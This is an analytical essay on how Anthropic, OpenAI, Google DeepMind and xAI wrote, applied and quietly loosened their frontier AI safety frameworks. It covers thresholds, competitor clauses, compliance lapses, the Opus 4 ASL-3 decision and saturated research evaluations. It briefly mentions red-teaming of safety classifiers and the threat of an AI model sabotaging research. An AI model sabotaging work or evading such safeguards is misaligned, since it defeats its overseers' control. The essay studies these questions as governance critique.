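Anthropic would share the test results with its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, and with the public "where possible". Any change to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. The company reserved the right, in consultation with governments, to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward a global catastrophe.

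At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy would make all decisions by default, including changes to the framework. An internal safety group would advise but could not block a decision. The board would see the reports and could reverse decisions. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations, though the safety group, the company's leaders or the board would decide how often. Anthropic mentioned outside audits only in its early guesses about ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined.

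Google DeepMind named no decision-maker in its Frontier Safety Framework and was still "exploring" whom to alert when a model reached a threshold and how to involve independent experts. One reader titled a response *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Mowshowitz was more positive about OpenAI's framework, writing in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that it exceeded expectations. But Mowshowitz also found it very vague in places, thought the Critical thresholds were too high, and warned that it depended on OpenAI "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

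### Sixteen companies promise to set thresholds

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai among them, along with the three companies that already had frameworks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

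The signatories promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They promised a response as strict as Anthropic's. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

The commitments left nearly everything else open, including which abilities counted as dangerous and how to test for them. Each company had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to choose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and explain how it had chosen them. A company could therefore promise to stop at a threshold before deciding what that threshold was. Pre-commitment is supposed to prevent this, although the company might still set the threshold before developing the model it applied to.

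The Seoul commitments did increase the number of companies that outsiders could hold to a deadline. Anyone could check in early 2025 whether a signatory had published a framework, even if they had no way to tell whether it was a good one.

### A workable pause or false confidence?

Supporters liked responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because people could agree on a pause before they agreed about the danger. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference article from late 2024, says that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* expresses excitement about the policies for similar reasons, and because published commitments help outsiders predict what a company will do.

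They also hoped that companies would learn by trial and error how to test and protect dangerous models, and that regulators could then copy what worked. In Karnofsky's sample timetable, outside audits and formal industry standards became more important after a year or two, and regulation followed. He expected that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large profits, and he wanted governments to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

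Some early readers feared that the policies would make regulation seem unnecessary. In response, METR revised its proposal in October 2023, a month after publishing it, to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. METR explained in a footnote that readers had also worried it would seem to call a conditional pause a good substitute for an immediate one, even if an immediate pause could work reliably worldwide. It added that opinions within the organisation varied.

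The most detailed criticism came later, from Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed OpenAI's first framework and early-2025 frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two other companies. Their first objection was that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since someone else may later get more out of the model. A developer that relies on low scores to show that a model is below a threshold is therefore treating a minimum estimate of the model's ability as a maximum.

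They also argued that the frameworks guard only against dangers somebody has already thought of. Anthropic had by then promised in its policy to make "a compelling case" that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. But it chose to leave highly persuasive models out of that policy, saying nobody understood them well enough, although OpenAI did have thresholds for persuasion.

Supporters largely conceded the point about tests. Karnofsky wrote that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, and that the approach was unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. The two sides disagreed about whether an imperfect threshold is better than none. If a company would otherwise have built the model without any test, even a flawed one will catch some dangers. But the framework may do more harm than good if it leads a government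 not to act or a worried employee not to object. No one has measured how often either happens.

Collman and colleagues wanted companies to estimate the total probability of catastrophe, including from dangers they had not identified, and to say how much risk they would accept. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that nobody can yet make such an estimate reliably. The MIRI authors replied to this sort of objection that even a guess should be stated as a number so that other people can challenge it. That is a good reason to publish an estimate but a weaker reason to make it the trigger for a pause, since a company could adjust a guess about unknown dangers even more easily than it could reinterpret a test.

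People can take the criticism seriously without sharing MIRI's belief that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* welcomed the idea, but its author later added that nobody knew how to write a policy that was predictably neither "way too aggressive" nor "super weak".

### Anthropic reviews its own first year

Anthropic published its review on 15 October 2024, the day its revised policy took effect. The company listed four ways it had fallen short of the old policy.

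The company finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation, and that this had led to better tests.

Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without amending the policy, and the old text was ambiguous about whether it had to. The company believed the new tasks were a better test of the same standard, which was work that would take an expert two to eight hours.

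More seriously, some of Anthropic's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Testers had not always told the model to reason step by step before answering, or used "best-of-N" (collecting several answers and keeping the best). If a model gets a hard question right 10% of the time, a tester who asks ten times and can recognise a good answer will get one about 65% of the time. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to test with close to its best techniques. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and said that its internal report had disclosed the gaps.

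Finally, in one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions because it had no technique that could show with confidence how far a model was from the danger threshold. The margin of 1.5 was therefore not based on measurement in that domain. Google DeepMind, which had chosen its own sixfold buffer five months earlier, would have to solve the same problem.

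Anthropic concluded that all four lapses had posed "minimal risk". That may well be true, since its models in 2024 were much weaker than the ones its thresholds described, and a delay of three days is trivial. But Anthropic was judging the seriousness of its own breaches, and no outsider had ever reviewed compliance with a policy of this kind.

The review is good evidence that precise rules help. Anthropic could tell that it was three days late and had missed a sixfold buffer only because it had set a deadline and specified the size of the buffer. If it had promised to test "regularly" and with "an adequate margin", it would have had no lapses to admit. Google DeepMind could not have published such a list because its framework was not yet in operation.

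An outsider who knew the dates of two rounds of tests could have caught the missed deadline, the least important of the lapses. Discovering the weak elicitation, which could have made a dangerous model look safe, would have required the testers' methods or the internal report. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A company that expects criticism for each admission, as researchers do when they declare a departure from a plan, has less reason to make another.

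### More flexible rules, and two changes missing from the list

Anthropic said it had learned that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policies more flexible. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) added flexibility by extending the interval between assessments from three months to six, although a fourfold increase in effective compute would still require a new assessment. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts by the company.

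Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because a quarterly deadline had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. This is plausible, but a three-day delay would have justified a short grace period at least as well as doubling the interval.

It also stopped specifying its tests in advance. The company would now assemble whatever evidence it had and argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not make the case, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. In one respect this was stricter than the old policy, under which the company treated a model as below a threshold unless a test indicated otherwise. But an outsider with the scores could have applied the old rule for autonomy, whereas under the new one the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to judge a whole argument.

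The autonomy threshold became a "checkpoint". A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks would no longer automatically need ASL-3 protections, but would trigger further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it studied the danger, and now thought it had set this one too low. The company made the change before it judged that any model had reached the checkpoint, which is the right time. However, it had just tested its latest models and knew roughly how close they were.

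In its place, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or by causing two years' worth of progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated the normal pace by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power (4.2 times), the gains from better algorithms (2.8 times) and the gains from improvements after training (3 times):

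4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year.

Two years of progress at that pace in a single year would mean 35², or 1,225 times, which the company rounded to about 1,000. The last of the three factors was an informal estimate. If it were 2 instead of 3, the normal pace would be about 24 times a year, and the threshold would fall to roughly 550.

The new biology threshold described the attacker more clearly than the old one had, as someone with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year. Anthropic would compare what this person could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It admitted it was unsure how to set an exact threshold. It kept a list of the abilities that would worry it, but planned to share this only with government testing bodies and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is reasonable here, but it left the public with only the word "significantly"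 to indicate how much the model would have to help.

The company also promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

The list of notable changes at the end of the new policy omits two other changes. One, which Collman and colleagues spotted, is that Anthropic dropped its promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. Anthropic still promised to rehearse a pause and to pause if necessary, and the promise to pause stayed in the policy until 2026.

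The other was a competitor clause, in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic could lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate. These were some of the conditions METR had wanted to attach to such a clause. The clause was still much easier to use than the 2023 emergency clause, which had required something like a rogue state and an imminent global catastrophe.

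Anthropic justified the clause by arguing that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". A footnote in its 2023 policy had rejected a similar argument. The footnote excluded other companies' language models from the background risk, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom" and because another company's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. Anthropic had kept both documents online, so readers could compare them and find the reversal.

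## 2025: thresholds take effect while the rules are edited

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which none of its models had needed before. It applied them because it had neither established nor ruled out that Opus 4 could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. In the two months before the release, Anthropic had amended that policy twice and OpenAI had replaced its framework.

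### A model that Anthropic could not clear

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved somewhat on harmless substitutes for weapons work but stayed far enough below the biological weapons threshold to need only ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. It also used tools better and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, improved more modestly and stayed under ASL-2.

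These findings compare one model with another, so they show that Opus 4 had moved closer to the threshold but not whether it had reached it. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was also tentative. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) quotes him telling TIME that the company's modeling suggested a user might be able to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

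In the hypothetical trial of forty novices, six succeeded with a model's help and three without it. This result doesn't show whether the model is dangerous or safe. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a team that wanted to release the model could point out that the trial had not proved any danger. Since October 2024, the same team has had to add safeguards unless it can make the case that the model is safe, so it no longer chooses whether the data must show danger or safety.

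This also changes a company's incentives for testing. If doubt leads to expensive safeguards, a company that believes its model is harmless has a reason to pay for a test good enough to show it, whereas a small or careless test is convenient if doubt leads to release without safeguards. Doubt matters most near a threshold, and it tends to last longest there. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model.

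Placing the burden of proof on safety still leaves some room for motivated reasoning. Anthropic's executives have to decide whether a model is "sufficiently" far below the threshold, and an executive who badly wants to release it can find thin evidence of safety convincing. In this case the executives were not convinced by thin evidence, which counts in the policy's favor.

This was an easier test of the policy than it may seem, because Anthropic had decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not the tests called for it. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. When the Opus 4 results came in, Anthropic could therefore admit doubt without delaying the launch. Preparing this way can make a company's promises easier to keep, and other companies would do well to copy it. But the episode does not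 show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model if the safeguards had been late.

The safeguards were substantial. Separate AI models, called classifiers, scanned users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past them. It also added more than 100 security controls, one of which required a second person to approve any employee's access to the model's weights. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. The policy had anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and the company reported 5.2%. Anthropic accepted some extra computing costs and expected to block some legitimate requests.

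Anthropic itself judged that these protections met the ASL-3 standard, and it reserved the right to remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### 31 March: one AI research threshold becomes two

Anthropic's 2024 policy had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could cross either by automating an entry-level researcher's work or by dramatically accelerating progress. Crossing it required at least ASL-3 security, which protects the model's weights from theft by most criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic also expected to need stronger security, enough to stop a state, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration".

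Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy made acceleration and automation separate thresholds. It raised the minimum security for acceleration to ASL-4, the level meant to stop states. For automation, it required ASL-3 and dropped the expectation of stronger security. In both cases, Anthropic would still have to explain in a written argument how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic called these changes "minor updates" that clarified which thresholds would need more than ASL-3.

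The same version added a second threshold for biological and other weapons, which a model would reach if it could substantially help a state program with moderate resources. Anthropic defined such help as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. This gave the company a specific capability to rule out when it decided that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection.

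Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which was meant to ensure that it never built a model at one level without knowing what the next looked like. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to keep a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's website mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

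Lovely, a journalist, noticed that the promise was missing when Opus 4 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the next level. Lovely answered that the original promise had covered the tests that would give warning as well as the thresholds, and that the tests were still missing.

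A reader of Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken anything, since the company had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Any rule triggered by doubt has this weakness. If a company sets some duties for when a model crosses a threshold and others for when it can't rule that out, calling its decision a precaution can free it from the first set. The simplest remedy is to make every duty apply in both cases.

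### 15 April: OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a competitor clause

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in 2023, graded models on their ability to persuade people. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion. OpenAI would now track only abilities whose risks were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defined "severe" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of its dangers needed a response from society as a whole. The company would keep its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continue to investigate influence operations.

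Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made previously mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. It also pointed out that a persuasive model is not necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had used chatbots to get people to question conspiracy theories. Mowshowitz was much harsher in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But people won over by a highly persuasive model may not want to undo the harm, and may not believe there is any.

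Anthropic had also left persuasion out, but it had never promised to measure it. OpenAI had made that promise and withdrew it after introducing a set of five criteria that persuasion did not meet. It did not explain in any detail which ones persuasion failed or why.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It thought nuclear risks were probably much more severe, but it could not study them fully without classified information. The move was candid, because a threshold that nobody can test is a poor check. It also means that even a serious danger can lose its binding threshold if it is hard to measure.

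Some of the edits made the framework more exact. OpenAI now compared a novice's success with what the same person could have done using the tools of 2021. It said its testers would use versions of the model that almost never refused, and would treat any result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. It also promised to decide, before running automated tests, which scores would signal possible danger. It called these scores "indicative thresholds" but did not publish them, and the final decision would still rest on "holistic judgment".

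The new framework had two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves itself, Critical meant either a superhuman research agent or a sustained speed-up in which a generation's worth of progress took one-fifth as long as in 2024. OpenAI's example was a generation in four weeks, kept up for several months. Three months at that pace would produce about three generations of models before the company could confirm that the speed-up had lasted. Mowshowitz made a similar calculation and concluded that by then it would be far too late to act. OpenAI called the speed-up a lagging indicator, so a cautious company would rely on the research-agent criterion instead.

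The competitor clause was also new, although OpenAI describes it in its list of changes as clarifying a focus on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is.

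These conditions make the clause harder to use than Anthropic's, which can apply when a rival is merely about to cross a threshold, but they still allow standards to fall. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the requirement about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

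Mowshowitz accepted part of the reasoning, because a precaution may do little good once someone else has released a model that poses the same danger. Mowshowitz also liked the public admission, but wanted OpenAI to name the reckless company and a trusted third party to compare the two companies' safeguards. Otherwise, each company could claim that the other had been reckless first.

Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes, which was incomplete. Its twelve entries leave out the removal of "unknown unknowns," which the first framework had treated as a danger in its own right. OpenAI published the new framework just before releasing its o3 model.

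### 14 May: more insiders fall outside the security standard

In its next edit, version 2.2, Anthropic changed a footnote about insider risk at ASL-3. Under version 2.1, it had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. It now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised" insiders.

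Anthropic now called insiders sophisticated if they had continuing access to the systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. Basic insiders had no such access and could not request it. An employee of ordinary skill who could request access therefore counted as sophisticated. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop the people best placed to steal the model, though the company did keep controls that affected them, such as approval by a second person.

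Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Its biological concern was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For a model that automates AI research, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

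The argument about employee numbers is the weakest of these, because one thief can publish or sell the weights, giving many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic said in its own report on the ASL-3 safeguards that a thief could run the model elsewhere, unmonitored, for as long as an attack required. The argument about likelihood is better, because if tricks are much easier than theft, money spent on stopping tricks may well prevent more harm.

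Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" on its website. In the comments on Lovely's article, a reader described it as a quiet weakening of the security requirements, and Lovely considered it a bigger retreat than the missing definition of ASL-4. The revision took effect about a week before Opus 4 became the first model the standard applied to. When Anthropic announced Opus 4, it said it would keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats", among other things. It did not say whether its security would have met the old wording.

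### Google DeepMind's framework becomes less exact

Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025, in February and September. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions and found the later one vaguer in several places. In February, one threshold was an AI model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. In September, the company removed the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". It also merged two cyberattack thresholds that had included numbers into one for all cyber risks.

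Other edits concerned what the company would do. In February it had said it "will" update its argument for a model's safety through further testing, but now it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". It replaced the three named internal councils that might take the decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision that lets it weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, so by September all three companies had something like a competitor clause.

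Stelling and colleagues found no change log or clear justification for these edits. They say the company may have learned that its earlier commitments were badly designed, or may have simplified its public text while keeping strict rules internally. Outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is true. The September framework did add one danger, harmful manipulation, which is close to the one OpenAI had dropped in April.

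### Telling learning from convenience

A company can change a published threshold in several ways, and some deserve more suspicion than others. It can clarify a phrase without changing which models the threshold catches. It can narrow a rule so that it applies to fewer cases, as Anthropic did with insiders. It can also raise a threshold, so that a model must be more capable before the same response follows. Anthropic did this when it split its AI research threshold in two. It had expected to need security against state attackers for models that could automate AI research, but after the split it required that security only at the higher threshold, for acceleration. Adding a competitor clause or replacing "will" with "may" makes a rule conditional. Finally, a company can delete a rule, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

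Companies tend to describe their edits as clarifications, so the label in a change log is poor evidence of whether a rule's meaning changed. A reader can check by looking for a case that the old and new wording would treat differently. Version 2.2 did more than clarify, because its wording and the earlier wording treat an employee who can request access to the weights differently.

Even deleting a rule can be justified. To judge whether a company edited a rule because it learned something or only to make compliance easier, a reader can ask when it made the edit, whether the edit loosened or tightened the rule, what evidence the company gave, and whether a model awaiting release would have failed the old version. The table applies these tests to the edits of spring 2025.

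| Edit | Timing | Direction | Reason given | Would a waiting model have failed the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic splits the AI research threshold | Under two months before Opus 4 | Tighter for acceleration, looser for automation | Clarity | Very probably not |
| Anthropic stops promising to define ASL-4 tests early | Under two months before Opus 4 | Looser | Thresholds do not come in neat levels | Yes, if Opus 4 counts as having reached ASL-3 |
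| OpenAI drops persuasion | Just before o3 | Looser | Persuasion does not fit the new criteria | OpenAI did not say |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Just before o3 | Looser, with conditions | A rival's release changes the baseline risk | No sign that OpenAI needed the clause for o3 |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | About a week before Opus 4 | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Anthropic did not say |

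The answer about the AI research threshold is probably correct because Anthropic still judged a much newer model to be below the automation threshold in February 2026. The reasons in the table are mostly arguments, which may be correct but which the company could usually have made a year earlier. New evidence, such as a test that turned out not to work, better explains why the rule had to change now.

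The last test is the most informative, and companies could easily make it possible. Anthropic could have assessed its security under both versions of the footnote and published the results, just as a careful researcher who departs from a plan reports the result both ways. If Opus 4 had passed under both, the suspicion would have had little basis.

Outsiders could apply this test to Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 it published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released its Grok 4 model, whose scores on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had a good reason to think the thresholds were wrong, but anyone who knew only the dates and the scores would find that hard to believe.

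Editing a rule shortly before a release is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because companies study a threshold most closely when a model is approaching it, and may only then discover that the wording is unclear or the test is poor. If a company never edited its rules near a release, it would sometimes apply a rule it knew to be wrong.

### How much suspicion a badly timed edit deserves

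Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows how these considerations combine. The numbers here are invented and do not describe any real company. Say that a company acts in good faith if it would have made the same edit with no model waiting, and out of convenience otherwise. A reader begins with no idea which is true and gives each a probability of 50%. The company then loosens a threshold just before a release. The reader thinks there was a 5% chance of seeing this under good faith and a 30% chance under convenience. The probability of good faith is now

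(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.025 ÷ 0.175 ≈ 14%.

The edit was unlikely either way, but it was six times as likely if the company was acting out of convenience, and only that ratio affects how far a reader's confidence should shift. Someone who started 90% confident in the company would still be 60% confident. Two readers can therefore see the same edit, reason correctly and disagree about what it means, which probably explains some of the arguments over Anthropic's footnote.

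The answer also depends on how often companies release models. OpenAI wrote in its April framework that it could now deploy better models more often than ever. When releases come every few weeks, almost any edit will fall shortly before one. If this raises a good-faith company's chance of making a badly timed edit from 5% to 20%, and nothing else changes, the reader who started with 50% confidence in the company's good faith ends at 40% instead of 14%.

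A company can regain some of this trust by publishing the waiting model's result under the old rule. Suppose an honest company would publish a passing result 80% of the time, and one that had loosened the rule for convenience only 10%. Seeing the result would then raise the reader's estimate that the company is honest from 14% back up to about 57%. A second badly timed loosening without any such result would lower the estimate from 14% to less than 3%, if the two edits are independent evidence.

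Reasonable edits can cause problems even for readers who never doubt the company's honesty. A government official might have read version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy and decided that there was no need to regulate the security of AI models, since the company was already guarding against most insiders. Six weeks later, Anthropic no longer promised to do that. Its reasons may have been sound, but the official wanted a published rule to give some assurance about what the company would do after changing its mind, and has learned that this one will hold only as long as Anthropic agrees with it.

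Lovely asked Anthropic what a commitment means if the company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, saying that changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This requirement does slow the company down, and Anthropic did log its changes, unlike most of the medical researchers caught switching their trials' outcomes. But the board and the trust are part of Anthropic's own governance. Lovely also pointed out that the trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, yet the company's website still listed only four directors.

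### Twelve frameworks scored against older industries

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, also measured how much the 2025 frameworks committed companies to do. They assessed the frameworks of twelve developers that had published one as promised at the Seoul summit, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published theirs.

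The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them, what it does about them, and who oversees the work. A framework scored 0% on a practice it did not mention and 100% on one it described to the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

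Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and its September edits had lowered its marks on several criteria. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

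A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Some company has already published each of those passages, which weakens the excuse that stricter wording is impossible. The gap was widest in oversight, where AI companies can borrow practices from older industries. It was narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best passages together scored only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

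The scores rate only the written frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A careful company with a short framework would score badly. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a threshold, not whether it was set at the right level, so a company could score well with thresholds that were far too high. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

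The scoring also required considerable judgment. Meta scored 21%, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rival assessment that covered more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, and they published their reasons for every score. Their standard was deliberately ambitious, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it had dealt with a third of the danger. The scores are most useful for comparing successive versions of one framework, because the researchers intend to keep their method fixed.

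They conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own practices than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. Lawmakers have meanwhile begun to use them to hold companies to account. California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The law makes companies' promises partly enforceable, but it also gives them a new reason to keep those promises vague. A developer that promises to test its models "as appropriate" runs much less risk of a fine than one that promises to test them every three months and can be fined for being three days late.

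## Late 2025 to early 2026: tests run out and judgment returns

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". That wording stayed the same until February 2026, but in the meantime Anthropic's models began to pass the tests it had used to show that they were below the threshold. Anthropic still officially classed Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as below it. By the second release, the main evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff.

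### Tests that only help when a model fails them

Nobody can quickly test whether a model could do a junior researcher's job for months, so Anthropic gave its models short tasks that any junior researcher should manage. A model that fails most of them can't do the whole job and so hasn't reached the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because the job also involves planning weeks of work, collaborating with colleagues and deciding which problems matter.

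One set of tasks came from Anthropic's training materials and past research projects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, a score below 0.6 would confidently rule out AI R&D-4. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The person who designed the tests had chosen 0.6 by judgment, and Anthropic had committed only to "closer scrutiny" of any model that scored higher.

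In another task, the model had to make a piece of AI software run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make it 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.5 made it 252 times faster at best. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. If Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 would have looked worse at this task than Opus 4.5.

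A few tests were still too hard. Neither model could write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language that passed 90% of the more complex checks, a score Anthropic equated with 40 hours of human work. But most tests were saturated, meaning models now scored too well for the results to rule anything out. Anthropic planned to stop using them.

### Eighteen employees, then sixteen

With Opus 4.5, Anthropic began to supplement the tests with a staff survey. By Opus 4.6, the decision rested mainly on the survey.

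| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | 16, from a wider range of jobs |
| Main question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | Will it probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools? |
| Rule for staying below the threshold | Under half say yes, and the median estimate of the productivity boost is below 3× | None set in advance |
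| Result Anthropic reported | Nobody said yes | Nobody said yes, after follow-up |
| Median productivity gain | 100% (2×) | 100% (2×) |

Before the follow-up, 11 of the 16 respondents thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to become a replacement within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

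Anthropic had a reason to ask, since several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. But it describes no similar check on the eleven who gave the reassuring answer. Suppose one respondent in five misreads the question, whichever way they answer. About one of the five who said yes would be mistaken, and about two of the eleven who said no. A company that checks only the people who said yes will end up with four yes answers, rather than the six or so it would get by checking everyone.

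Even on the first answers, Opus 4.6 would have stayed below the threshold under the previous survey's rule, since five of sixteen is under half and the median boost was well below 3×. Dropping the rule was therefore not what kept the model below the threshold. The rule was too lenient, because Anthropic could still have counted the threshold as ruled out if seven of the sixteen had said that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

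Anthropic also surveyed a wider sample instead of only its heaviest users, because it worried that the heaviest users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged, though, that people with little experience of a model are poor judges of it. The wider sample gave a lower average productivity gain, 152% instead of 220%. The change would have suited a team that wanted to release the model, but there was also a reasonable argument for it.

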